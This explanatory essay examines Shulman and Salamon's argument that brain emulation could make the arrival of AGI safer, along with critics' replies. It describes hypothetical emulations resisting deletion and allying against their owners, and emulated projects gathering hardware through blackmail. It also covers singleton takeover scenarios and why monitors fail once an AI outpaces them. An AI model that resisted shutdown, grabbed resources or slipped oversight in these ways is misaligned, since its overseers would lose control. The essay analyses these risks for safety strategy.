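# Carl Shulman's case for whole brain emulation as a platform for safe AGI

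## What was proposed, by whom and when

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a hypothetical technology that would model a particular person's brain on a computer, accurately enough for the model to behave as that person would. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Around 2010 Carl Shulman, working with Anna Salamon, argued that brain emulations might be a safer starting point for AGI than software that engineers design from scratch. Both worked with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They were in contact with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, which studied threats to humanity's long-term survival.

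Neither of them expected a world of emulations to last. Emulated researchers could design AGI just as human researchers could, only faster, so emulation would lead to something more powerful. They hoped emulated people would handle that step better than ordinary people would. Nobody seems to have written up the case as one finished paper. It is spread across a conference talk and its abstract, a paper about emulation societies, and some comments on an internet forum.

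### Copying a brain

Making an emulation takes three steps. The first is to scan a brain in very fine detail. Software then interprets the scan by tracing the cells, finding the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and estimating how each part behaves. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an FHI technical report known as the Roadmap, sets out what each step would require.

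They took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level workings. A simulation only has to match the outward results, while an emulation also has to match the causal process inside. The Roadmap has a strict version of this. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f as inputs I come in, and produces outputs by a rule g:

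x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

No brain is likely to meet that standard. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences between the copy and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a weaker test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that passed would still diverge from the original person, but no further than the original might have diverged anyway. Shulman's argument needs nothing stronger, because it depends on what emulations would do and leaves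 open whether they would be conscious.

The Roadmap hypothesises that engineers could, in principle, emulate a brain without knowing why the arrangement of its parts produces intelligence. They would need a complete inventory of those parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours.

The alternatives differ in what their builders have to understand and in what the machine inherits from a human. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes the main ones. De novo AI, which includes the language models of the 2020s, uses algorithms that engineers devise or train without a brain as the template. Neuromorphic AI uses principles from the brain without reproducing any particular person, so its builders need some understanding of how brains work, and the machine need not have anyone's character.

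Low-fidelity emulation is a less clearly defined category, covering copies good enough to do useful work but not to preserve the original person's character and values. In *Will the emulations save us from the robots*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter gave the examples of deranged or inhuman brainlike structures, minds recovered from damaged brains, artificial infants, and generic humans who are copies of nobody. (Eth places the generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and true emulation.) All of these start from brain data, but they lose what made emulation attractive, the chance to choose a known and trusted person and get a faithful copy.

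### The fear of AGI from scratch

Salamon's 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, gives the proposal its usual name. In it she explained why a powerful AI could be dangerous even without malice. An intelligent agent rearranges the world to suit its goals. The more intelligent it is, the more deeply it does so, and most very large-scale changes would kill us. Values vary starkly between animal species, and the range possible for designed minds seems much wider. She compared creating a powerful AI that would want to keep humans around to "threading a needle".

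She also gave four reasons to expect the change to come quickly. Whoever has one AGI can copy it onto all the hardware accumulated by then. The same program can move to faster machines. Copies of a single mind should coordinate more easily than separate people do. And an AGI as good at research as its designers could work on improving itself.

The first three of these also apply to emulations, so emulations could be dangerous too. Their advantage was that their values would start out human. Salamon wryly qualified even that, telling the audience that emulations "do care about your arrangement of atoms, maybe" while showing a slide of soldiers marching.

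### The record, 2007 to 2014

The Roadmap grew out of a workshop that FHI held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. The workshop set aside social consequences and ethics to concentrate on feasibility, and Sandberg and Bostrom called the resulting report a first draft. Their introduction gives scientific, economic, personal and philosophical reasons for interest in emulation, but making AI safer is not among them. They count spin-offs for neuromorphic engineering as a benefit, though Shulman would later have reason to see them as a hazard.

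Shulman's earliest published writing on emulations appeared in November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, during a long debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute about how suddenly advanced AI would change the world. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, posted on 22 November, Shulman (2008) argued that the first project to make cheap emulations could set them to improving emulation software and so cause an explosion of progress. In a second post the next day, he considered whether emulations would submit to deletion once they could no longer pay for their hardware. He did not recommend emulation as a route to safety in either post, and these two posts alone would suggest that he was worried about the technology.

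The safety argument had many supporters by 2009. At that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Salamon opened with the danger from AIs that have other uses for the matter we are made of, and Sandberg presented a technical roadmap for emulation, as Reason magazine reported. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports that in an informal poll at a Summit workshop, the "vast majority" of participants thought that emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI.

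The poll is weak evidence. Salamon reports no count, and the people polled were at an event where AI risk was already a leading concern. Recollections also differ slightly. One participant remembered that the only dissenters were people working on AGI themselves. In another account there were none, and its author attributed the result mainly to fear of a hard takeoff, meaning a very rapid jump from modest to overwhelming AI, and hardly at all to optimism about emulation. The poll does establish that the preference for emulation was common in these circles before Shulman and Salamon set out their arguments for it, so they were developing a view that many of their colleagues already held.

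On 27 January 2010 Shulman gave a seminar at the Oxford Martin School, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman 2010). The announcement describes him as an independent scholar supported by the Singularity Institute, who had earlier worked at a hedge fund and attended law school. He discussed groups of related programs whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He called these groups superorganisms and thought they could either override human values or help solve global coordination problems.

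Soon afterwards, the author of a LessWrong post titled "Hedging our Bets: The Case for Pursuing Whole Brain Emulation to Safeguard Humanity's Future" argued that we should concentrate on emulation first. Designing a safe AI from scratch, the author reasoned, would require reverse-engineering both consciousness and morality, whereas plenty of reasonably sane minds already exist to be copied. The post compares a world in which scientists build an AI they believe to be friendly, examine it as best they can, and connect it to the internet with one in which they upload a thousand of their best engineers, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If a few of the uploads turn out to be sociopaths, the rest can restrain them, while the first world has no similar safeguard.

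Shulman replied in the comments that people at both institutes agreed that having emulations before de novo AI would be better for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent loss), though he qualified this as "probably (but unstably in the face of further analysis)". His reason was that a singleton built on emulations seemed to him more likely to go right than an AI whose designers had put ease of development ahead of safety. "Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a single decision-making order at the top level of the world, able to prevent challenges to itself. Shulman's comparison leaves open how emulation would fare against a careful AI project. He called it "much less clear" whether speeding up emulation research was the best use of additional effort.

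The written version of the seminar, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), came out the same year. Its abstract is close to the seminar's, but it covers only emulations rather than intelligent software in general. The date comes from the Institute's citation; Hanson, who replied at length in *Shulman On Superorgs*, described the paper as undated. His reply prompted a discussion on LessWrong, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, where a commenter who was evidently Shulman explained that he did not assume emulation would come first and thought it probably would not; the paper explores what would follow if it did.

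The fullest statement came in August 2011 at AGI-11, the fourth annual Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, in Mountain View, California. The abstract, posted on the conference website that June, had a question for a title and listed only Salamon as author. In it, she named three ways emulations might help: people could prepare institutions for them, fast copies could watch over later AIs, and fast researchers could rely more on theory and less on brute computing power. Salamon gave the talk and told the audience that it was joint work with Shulman, who would join the panel discussion afterwards.

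MIRI released the video, slides and transcript in January 2014 and credited "Salamon & Shulman". Other citations put Shulman first, which may be why people often call the argument Shulman's. *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, a detailed catalogue of his work, lists a talk under this title but no paper. A related presentation in December 2012 was about whether untrustworthy emulations could help to make trustworthy ones. Bostrom cites it as a paper, but the timeline's compilers could find only a video.

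### Two questions

"Hedging our Bets" inferred directly from the claim that emulation first would be safer that we should work on emulation first. Shulman accepted the premise, with reservations, but declined to draw the conclusion, treating the two as separate questions.

The conditional question asks whether the arrival of AGI would be safer if emulation came first. The practical question asks whether speeding up emulation research would reduce the risk. A little arithmetic brings out the difference. Suppose that p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances that emulation, de novo AI or neuromorphic AI arrives first, and that q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the chances of a good outcome in each case. Leaving other routes aside, the overall chance of a good outcome is

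p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃

The conditional question is about the q's, mainly whether q₁ is larger than q₂. The practical question is how the whole sum changes when somebody puts money or effort into brain research. That depends on how the p's change and on whether an earlier arrival date lowers the q's by leaving less time to prepare.

Someone can be quite sure that emulation would be safer and still oppose funding it, because the funding could also make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. In an invented example, the chance of a good outcome is 60% if emulation comes first, 40% if de novo AI does, and 20% if neuromorphic AI does. (According to Eth, Bostrom also puts neuromorphic AI last for safety.) If a research programme cut de novo AI's chance of coming first by ten percentage points, and added three to emulation's chance and seven to neuromorphic AI's, the overall chance of a good outcome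 would fall by 0.8 points. To avoid lowering it, emulation would have to gain at least half of what de novo AI lost.

One reader of Shulman's comment objected that he had only listed uncertainties, which might point in any direction, and had given no real reason against promoting emulation. Shulman largely conceded this. He answered that he had meant to record the agreement that emulation was preferable, and to point out that the most likely route to survival may not be the best place to direct additional effort. In another exchange on the forum, he distinguished uncertainties over fixed facts about which algorithms and technologies are possible from uncertainties over how much activism or funding can achieve.

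Salamon built the 2011 talk around the same division. She described the present as an unstable state that could end in totalitarianism, extinction, or an intelligence explosion (a runaway improvement in machine intelligence) that people either control or fail to control. She thought a world of emulations would be unstable too. On the conditional question, she answered that passing through that world would probably improve the odds of a good ending. She was "most uncertain about" whether anyone could make emulation come first, and said only that acceleration was worth investigating. The commenter in *Will the emulations save us from the robots* found the same split among others who had thought about the matter. Many believed that a faithful emulation would be a great gain if it were "magically dropped in our laps", but did not believe that pushing for one would make anybody safer.

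## Why emulations might make later AI safer

Salamon bases her hopeful answer to the conditional question partly on what emulations would be like and partly on how fast they would run. Shulman's 2010 paper adds a more ambitious reason, based on the kind of society emulations might form. Several of these reasons are in tension with each other.

### A known quantity

People have a lot of experience with other people and none with AGI. In her abstract for the 2011 conference, Salamon proposed to use that experience in two ways, by choosing carefully whom to copy and by preparing institutions before the copies existed. She had in mind mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people benefit from behaving as the rule-maker hopes. Such rules are hard to write for a machine whose goals nobody yet knows.

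*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises a similar case that Bostrom made in 2014. He argued that humans and emulations could understand one another through ordinary empathy, that emulations would have roughly human motives, and that progress would be slower because emulation needs huge investments in scanning and recording equipment. The investment argument is the weakest, since most of that spending comes before the first emulation runs and further copies need only computing time.

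A commenter on LessWrong added that emulation is nearly all-or-nothing, because a copy that works at all should have motives fairly close to the original's, unless low-fidelity emulations arrive first. A team building an emulation therefore has less to gain by skimping on safety than a team building de novo AI, which can skimp and still get a machine that works.

That makes the choice of the original person very important, and *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) urges great care in making it. Salamon suggested that a project could also restart the same person from the same saved moment, test them repeatedly, and then fit them into a narrow role in a larger system that would be more predictable than any individual. She illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison laid out so that a guard can watch every inmate, and conceded that moral objections might prevent this approach.

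Participants in the 2010 forum discussion objected that people misuse power. Our knowledge of human conduct comes from people who get tired, grow old, need other people's cooperation and can lose their positions. Nobody has observed a person who thinks a thousand times faster than everyone else and exists in a million copies, so we know least about human nature in the situation that matters. Repeatedly testing an emulation would help, because the examiners could learn from every attempt while the emulation remembered none of them, but the examiners would still have to think of the right temptations in advance.

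An emulation's values might also change after the copying. Salamon warned that emulated brains could "become inhuman fast" once anyone began editing them. Shulman expected most alterations, such as software imitations of drugs, surgery or genetic changes, to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. A few might make it more productive, and an employer would copy those altered versions whether or not they kept the original's values.

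I would keep a modest version of this premise. I think an unedited copy of a decent person is more likely to be safe than a machine we know nothing about. But this advantage shrinks as people learn more about the AI they have, which is partly why *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis, calls the safety case weak.

### Turning a lead into thinking time

In an arms race, developers have a reason to drop safety work that slows them down. Salamon argued that a group with fast emulations could do this work without losing its lead. Her example was the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. A four-year lead would give emulations 400 subjective years if they ran 100 times faster than humans, and 4,000 if they ran 1,000 times faster. The group would need a lot of hardware to run its researchers that fast.

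Fast researchers can also build a dangerous AI sooner, and so can a rival's. Suppose that a reckless design takes D subjective years of work, and that a safe one takes M years more. A rival gets equally fast emulations L calendar years after the leader and goes straight for the reckless design. The leader finishes the safe design first only if

(D + M)/s < L + D/s,  which simplifies to  M < sL

If safety takes an extra 200 subjective years of work, a leading project whose emulated researchers think at 100 times human speed needs a lead of more than two calendar years. At 1,000 times human speed, it needs a little over ten weeks. With no lead, it can't do any extra safety work without falling behind, however fast its researchers think. Faster emulations also finish the same work in less calendar time, so governments and other people living at ordinary speed have less time to notice and intervene.

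The argument therefore needs one group that is ahead, stays ahead, and wants to spend its lead on safety. The feedback loop in Shulman's first post of 2008 gives some reason to think that a lead could grow. It starts once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire. Hardware then limits progress, where the supply of experts used to. If K is the knowledge accumulated so far, in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can support, then

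dK/dt = h × e(K)

The growth of knowledge (K) depends on how efficiency (e) changes as K increases. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes those intervals ten times shorter, so a doubling every year becomes one about every five weeks. If efficiency rises faster than that, the doublings come closer and closer together. If efficiency levels off, knowledge grows by the same amount each year.

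Shulman expected the leading project to look for enough hardware to set off an intelligence explosion. A government could give the project much of the country's server capacity, and would probably seize a private project if it found out about one. A firm that kept its project secret could have its emulations produce music, games and books to sell online under another company's name, or bargain with or blackmail a few billionaires who controlled server farms.

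The post explains how a group might get far ahead, but gives little reason to expect that group to be cautious. A project in such a race has a strong incentive to put its researchers to work on making more and cheaper researchers, and to leave AI safety until later.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. But Salamon's 4,000 subjective years require abundant hardware on the day emulations arrive, so the slower processors that would give the world time to adjust would also leave the leader fewer subjective years to use.

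### Slower computers

Speed also changes the relation between a researcher and a computer. Suppose a computer performs C operations per calendar second. An emulation running s times faster than a human lives through s subjective seconds in that time, so it gets only

C/s

operations per subjective second. A training run of thirty calendar days would feel like eight years to a researcher at 100 times human speed, and like 82 years at 1,000 times.

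Researchers who must wait 82 years for an experiment will think hard about whether to run it. Salamon hoped that this would push emulated researchers towards theory and away from trial and error on a vast scale. That would be good for safety, assuming people who know why a design works can better predict what it will do.

In the talk, Salamon connected this with Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Better hardware makes brute force easier for ordinary researchers every year. But emulations would speed up along with their computers, so computing power (C) and the emulations' speed (s) would rise together, and C/s would stay roughly constant. An experimental AI would also seem to the emulations to run slowly, and many copies of them could watch different parts of it at once.

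However, a laboratory can still run as many operations per calendar year as before, and its researchers can do more thinking in that time. A rival in a hurry can use both the computing and the extra thought. The pressure towards theory works best on researchers who already feel they have time, so it depends on the same secure lead as the previous argument. Better theory could also make a dangerous AI easier to build.

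Emulations could easily monitor early, clumsy AI prototypes, but monitoring would get harder as the AI overtook them, just as it became more important. Emulating a brain cell by cell is likely to be a computationally inefficient way of producing thought. If a new AI could do the same thinking with a thousandth of the computing power, it could run a thousand times faster than the emulations supervising it on equal hardware.

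### Copies, deletion and superorganisms

Both arguments from speed would be much stronger if something could stop rivals from racing. Shulman's paper on superorganisms explains why a world of emulations would be unstable and how emulations might prevent such races.

Shulman begins by noting that people are far more productive at some moments than at others, depending on how tired, bored or distracted they are. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards to free the hardware. He thought this might multiply output severalfold. Training offers larger gains because they accumulate. An employer could teach a million copies by different methods, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the others.

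A superorganism's members would accept such an arrangement, while an ordinary self-concerned person would try to escape it. Shulman thought some people already hold views that might lead them to accept it too. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not being the very same person. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman notes that this case concerns a person's successor, not a sibling copy. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a country, especially if other copies would carry on their projects.

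If copying is cheap, competition would lead employers to make more copies until wages barely cover the rent on the hardware. Even a modest advantage would then let one lineage outbid another for the means to exist. Shulman had worked through the consequences in his second post of 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In his example, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live on a company's servers. A new programming language makes their skill obsolete, copies of Bob offer to do the work for less, and the Alices learn that the company will shortly evict them. Shulman thought they would probably resist and find allies, since nearly everyone else would expect the same fate. He argued that owners could keep their wealth only if they could reliably make whole lineages submit to deletion, and that anyone with that much control over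 emulations could also use them to create a singleton.

The 2010 paper explains where such control might come from. A saved copy of an emulation would keep the loyalties it had when it was saved. Its owners could test those loyalties exhaustively, run as many copies as they liked, and replace each one after a short period of work, before experience could change its loyalties. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy this way, with perhaps one official for every other resident. It could then ban weapons of mass destruction, enforce a liberal constitution, or set up a tyranny with no obvious way of ending.

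Rival states could use the same technique to uphold a treaty. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which could look everywhere but send only short, public messages. Regularly returning the inspectors to an earlier saved state would keep them from bringing home military secrets. If enough states joined, the result would be a singleton.

A singleton has no rival, so M can be as large as safety requires. One LessWrong commenter imagined the singleton taking billions of subjective years to design a safe AI. If designing a safe AI is far harder than designing a reckless one, the singleton version of the emulation argument may be the only one that provides enough time.

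Shulman acknowledged that superorganisms would make a singleton with terrible values more likely, even as they made ruinous competition less likely. They could also be dangerous before any singleton existed. He imagined a power that could destroy its enemy but would lose 90% of its own population in doing so. Self-concerned people would recoil from this, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and replace its lost members afterwards. And by the time anyone had established order, competition might already have produced emulations with quite inhuman values. He recommended selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, so the argument again depends on how well we can know and trust them.

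### Hanson's reply

In his October 2011 reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson rejected most of this. He found two arguments in the paper: a general one that evolution favours large groups with shared values, and a specific one that emulations could share values unusually easily.

Hanson answered the general argument by noting that, historically, organisms, teams and firms have achieved a good deal of shared loyalty, while species, nations and the world have achieved much less. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values drift apart. It is also unclear whether a mind keeps its values in something like a small file, separate from everything else it knows. Finding and removing differences could take substantial resources, and groups with identical values can still coordinate badly. On the forum thread *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a critic objected that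 the parts of a future civilisation would communicate constantly and so would hardly evolve independently. Hanson replied that he meant only that nobody could predict one part perfectly by looking at the others.

For emulations in particular, he thought that constantly reverting to one saved copy would throw away innovation. Copies in different jobs learn different things, which may be impossible to merge into one mind. The best single template for the average job could be much worse at each job than a specialist. Making people even more loyal to their team would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility, since evolution and culture have already long shaped our loyalty.

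He also thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He observed that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough. He concluded that groups of emulations would be, at most, somewhat larger than today's organisations.

The difficulty of separating values from the rest of a mind weakens Shulman's general argument more than his particular argument about restoring saved copies, because restoring a copy restores the whole mind and nobody has to find the values inside it. The loss of innovation is a stronger objection. I think it is decisive against a world economy run by copies of one person, but it matters less for guards and inspectors, who could do useful work for a few days from the same starting point without learning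 much. A singleton might need uniformity only in its security force, and the rest of the economy could remain varied.

Contracts are also less simple than Hanson suggests. Millions of debtors who promised to accept deletion might rather fight, so somebody has to enforce the contracts, probably with emulated police. Hanson expected mild selection for people who keep such bargains to be enough. That is possible, and accepting one's own death under a contract is certainly a weaker disposition than total devotion to a group. But somebody must still keep the police loyal, and an obvious way is to use short-lived copies made from a trusted saved state.

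Hanson seems to me strongest on scale. Shulman shows how one state could control its own territory. To get from there to a world order, he needs either conquest by whoever is ahead or an inspection treaty that every serious power would have to trust with access to its computers. Both are conceivable, but showing that they are feasible falls far short of showing that either is likely.

### Who controls the computers

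That trust depends heavily on computer security, which Eckersley and Sandberg put near the centre of their analysis. They concluded that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing power in practice, but that its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing power is easy to steal. Hanson's contracts and Shulman's inspection teams both require good computer security, because without it a thief could copy a trusted emulation, alter it, and run it on other people's machines.

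They applied the same test to openness. Publishing the methods and software should make the technology safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but could make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They thought some arguments supported the more hopeful case and tentatively favoured open research. Openness weakens Salamon's argument, though, because a group that publishes everything has almost no lead, and so very little time to think, however fast its emulations run.

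They also suggested, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because the first population of emulations would then be larger. Shulman prefers careful selection, which favors a small group of early emulations, and nobody has shown how to weigh that against the safety of a larger group.

### Emulations as tools

The argument so far treats emulations as tools for making AI safe, but if they are conscious or otherwise matter morally, the methods that make them useful may treat them terribly. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate this with an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tricks her into thinking she has escaped, watches what she does, and erases her memory and adjusts her mind if it dislikes the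 result. It also restores her to her most productive states, deletes copies of her freely, and trains her to be deeply averse to examining her own values.

They identify ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her: creating her as a means, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, keeping her under surveillance, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her any political say. The proposals of 2010 and 2011 involve several of these. Shulman's staged situations require deception and his saved states require mass deletion, while Salamon's Panopticon requires surveillance and confinement.

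The company might answer that Emma's life is good on balance, perhaps because it gives her plenty of pleasure in compensation. Bradley and Saad reply that firms would be unlikely to pay for this, much as most farm animals get no compensation now. They add that a benefit does not normally cancel a wrong, and that a happy later copy does nothing for an earlier one the company has deleted. The company might also argue that a less scrupulous competitor would otherwise get there first. This is the arms race again, since decent treatment also takes time and so adds to M.

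Emma is a composite with no original, whereas Shulman and Salamon hoped to copy a chosen person, who could agree beforehand to tests, confinement and even some deception, as people do in medical trials. Such consent would answer part of the objection. But a copy might change her mind after a week of this treatment, and the standard remedy in these proposals is to restore a version of her from before she changed it.

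Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that developers should delay until they have resolved the moral problems. They do not claim that ethical treatment is impossible. An emulation project that followed their advice would have to give up or redesign many of the controls that were supposed to make it safe, and would need a longer lead to do so.

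## Whether speeding up emulation research would help

### Three inputs, and who else can use them

In her 2011 talk, Salamon asked what a funder could speed up. The main inputs to emulation are computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience (the mathematical study of how neurons process signals). She thought hardware progress would be hard to speed up. Imaging seemed more promising, since some groups had already begun to automate it. She thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, and that more research funding could help there.

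But all three inputs also speed up neuromorphic AI. A faster computer will run either kind of program. Images of brain tissue help neuroscientists work out how circuits process information, and AI engineers can use what they learn. Salamon asked which technology each input would help more, and by how much, but did not answer.

Eth offers part of one. Emulation presumably takes more hardware, because the computer has to reproduce many details that neuromorphic AI can leave out. It also takes more detailed knowledge of the brain, whereas neuromorphic AI takes a better grasp of the principles. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that hardware, scanning and neuroscience become good enough for emulation at dates H, S and N. Neuromorphic AI needs only enough hardware, at date h, and enough understanding of the brain's principles, at date n. Each technology has to wait for the last of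 its inputs, so emulation comes first only if

max(H, S, N) < max(h, n)

If neuromorphic AI needs less hardware, h is earlier than H, and the condition becomes

n > max(H, S, N)

In other words, people must learn to copy a brain before they understand it well enough to imitate it. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding its intelligence, this is possible, but not especially likely. Money spent on scanning brings S forward, but it probably brings n forward too, because neuroscientists use the same scans to look for the principles behind the brain's intelligence.

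Eth thinks emulation would benefit from nanoscale neural probes, which would record activity inside a living brain in finer detail than a single cell. He argues that much of the brain's information processing happens at that scale, so emulation is unlikely without such probes. But he also expects large numbers of them to reveal the structure and function of neural circuits, which would help designers of neuromorphic AI. He supports speeding up emulation only if that makes emulation more likely to come first, makes de novo AI less likely to, and doesn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to. This is a sensible test, but it is not clear that the probes would pass it.

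### Shulman's doubts and Yudkowsky's objection

In his 2010 forum comment, Shulman assumed that anyone trying to speed up emulation would work on scanning or neuroscience rather than try to change the general trend in hardware. He then gave three reasons to doubt that this was the best use of extra effort.

Some preparations take a long time however much money people spend on them. The theory needed for safe AI might be harder to rush than the institutions needed to manage emulations, in which case people should start on the theory now. Or the institutions might take longer, because they depend on political influence that takes decades to build. Neither possibility is a reason to develop emulation sooner, and if the institutions take longer, an earlier arrival would leave less time to build them.

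Shulman also worried that emulation research could speed up other kinds of AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested that the knowledge needed for emulation might make powerful AI possible well before emulation itself. If so, faster scanning would mainly bring AI sooner, and more of that AI would be neuromorphic.

He was also unsure how much warning each path would give. When a danger is visible in advance, people with the right skills may act on it even if their incentives are weak. A donor who cares unusually strongly about the distant future can therefore achieve more where there is little warning. If emulation comes after years of visible scanning work, governments may prepare for it without the donor's help, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

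Yudkowsky put most weight on the spillover. According to a later LessWrong comment, evidently by Shulman, Yudkowsky thought that faithful emulations of particular people gave humanity better odds than other AI did on average, counting both friendly and unfriendly AI. But he expected a push on neuroscience and imaging to produce brain-inspired AI or low-fidelity emulations first. He thought these were unlikely to be safe and much worse than either faithful emulations or an AI carefully designed to be friendly. The push would also bring the whole transition forward, leaving less time for safety work and for finding out which path deserved support.

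The commenter compared the problem to "airplanes before ornithopters". Engineers learned enough about lift to build fixed-wing aircraft long before they could build a good ornithopter, a machine that flies by flapping its wings. Similarly, researchers could learn enough about brains to build AI before they can emulate a brain.

Eth plots the expected safety of an AI against its resemblance to a human brain, and the resulting J-shaped curve helps to explain why a near miss could be so bad. Safety falls at first, because brain-like systems are messy and hard to align with any chosen set of values. It rises steeply only near the far end, where the machine resembles a person closely enough to have human compassion. A research programme aiming for that end may have to pass through the bottom of the curve, where other people can stop and sell what they have. Shulman (2012) warned in *Could we use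 untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that crude emulations may come first and that a business or state that waits for better ones could lose an enormous competitive advantage.

### Getting the scans ready first

In the same LessWrong exchange, another participant proposed two ways around this. Funders could push neuroscience and imaging hard enough that faithful emulation would be ready as soon as computers could run anything brain-like, which would leave developers little reason to build cruder versions. Or funders could push imaging alone, so that excellent scans would be available when neuroscientists learned to model neurons, and nobody would be tempted to use poor ones.

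As an example with invented dates, suppose that hardware will be ready for emulation in 2050, neuroscience in 2055 and scanning in 2060, and that engineers will understand the brain well enough to build neuromorphic AI in 2058. Neuromorphic AI then comes two years before emulation. A programme that brings scanning forward to 2052 could bring emulation forward to 2055, before neuromorphic AI. But if the extra scans also bring engineers' understanding forward by more than three years, neuromorphic AI still comes first, and sooner than it would have otherwise.

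Shulman agreed that imaging was the most attractive of the three inputs to speed up, but he did not think this meant anyone should do so. Brain-inspired AI would probably need less hardware than emulation, since its designers could exploit the differences between brains and computers. Changing the balance between the inputs would change the odds, but he saw no likely way to reach "probably WBE" unless future developers were extremely willing to hold back.

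The other participant thought neuromorphic AI might not be feasible in time. Without detailed scans, turning simulated neurons into a general intelligence could take an impractical amount of trial and error. The participant guessed that if faithful emulation was feasible, there was perhaps a 50% chance that neuromorphic AI was too. Shulman pointed out that this left out low-fidelity emulations. The participant replied that many of those might be too impaired to hide their insanity from their overseers or to build anything more powerful. With the right research, the participant added, faithful emulations might arrive at nearly the same time as low-fidelity ones. Shulman thought this timing would be very hard to achieve without a singleton, or a project with a massive lead that was willing to use it.

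Shulman's main objection was that better imaging becomes public technology, so it speeds up every emulation project and gives the safety-minded ones no special advantage. The participant answered that careful projects need good scans more than careless ones do. This is a fair point, because if a reckless team would have used a poor scan anyway, good public scans mostly remove a delay for its careful rival. Shulman allowed that better scans might reduce the careful team's disadvantage somewhat, but they would not give that team the lead it needs for safety work.

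Excellent scans could also make the arrival of emulation more abrupt. If many scanned brains are already in storage when neuroscientists learn to model neurons, whoever solves that last problem can start running emulations at once. Otherwise, somebody first has to slice and image brains on an industrial scale, which gives other countries time to notice and negotiate. But a shortage of scans would mean that fewer people could be copied during the early growth of the emulation population. Hanson had noted both effects. He thought a sudden insight into modelling cells could cause a disruptive transition, while slow progress in scanning might fill the world with trillions of copies of the first person scanned.

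The participant also challenged Shulman's standard of comparison. The Singularity Institute was supporting research in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and this research could also help people build dangerous AI. Shulman thought it was better targeted than emulation research because it drew talented people into AI safety. The participant replied that targeting is not enough. For example, if the chances of friendly and unfriendly AI start at 0.5% and 80%, work that multiplies the first by ten and the second by only 1.1 raises the first by 4.5 percentage points and the second by 8.

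That argument also applies to imaging, and nobody in the exchange had numbers good enough to settle it. Shulman estimated that the Institute and FHI had together spent some person-months, not person-years, on these questions. Given how little he knew, he preferred to build up money and research capacity that people could later direct wherever needed.

### The workshop of 2011

In 2009, most of those polled at a Singularity Summit workshop preferred emulation to come first. At a two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit, the Institute asked a group whether speeding up emulation research would help. The group estimated roughly a 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first, whether or not its designers had tried to make it friendly. Such a low estimate might favour alternatives, but the group also thought that neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation.

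The group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. They treated timelines as the most important tiebreaker. They thought acceleration would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, which seemed to lower the chance of a good outcome. The published report acknowledges many shortcomings in how the organisers gathered the estimates, so the conclusion is better evidence of what informed people believed in 2011 than of the true odds.

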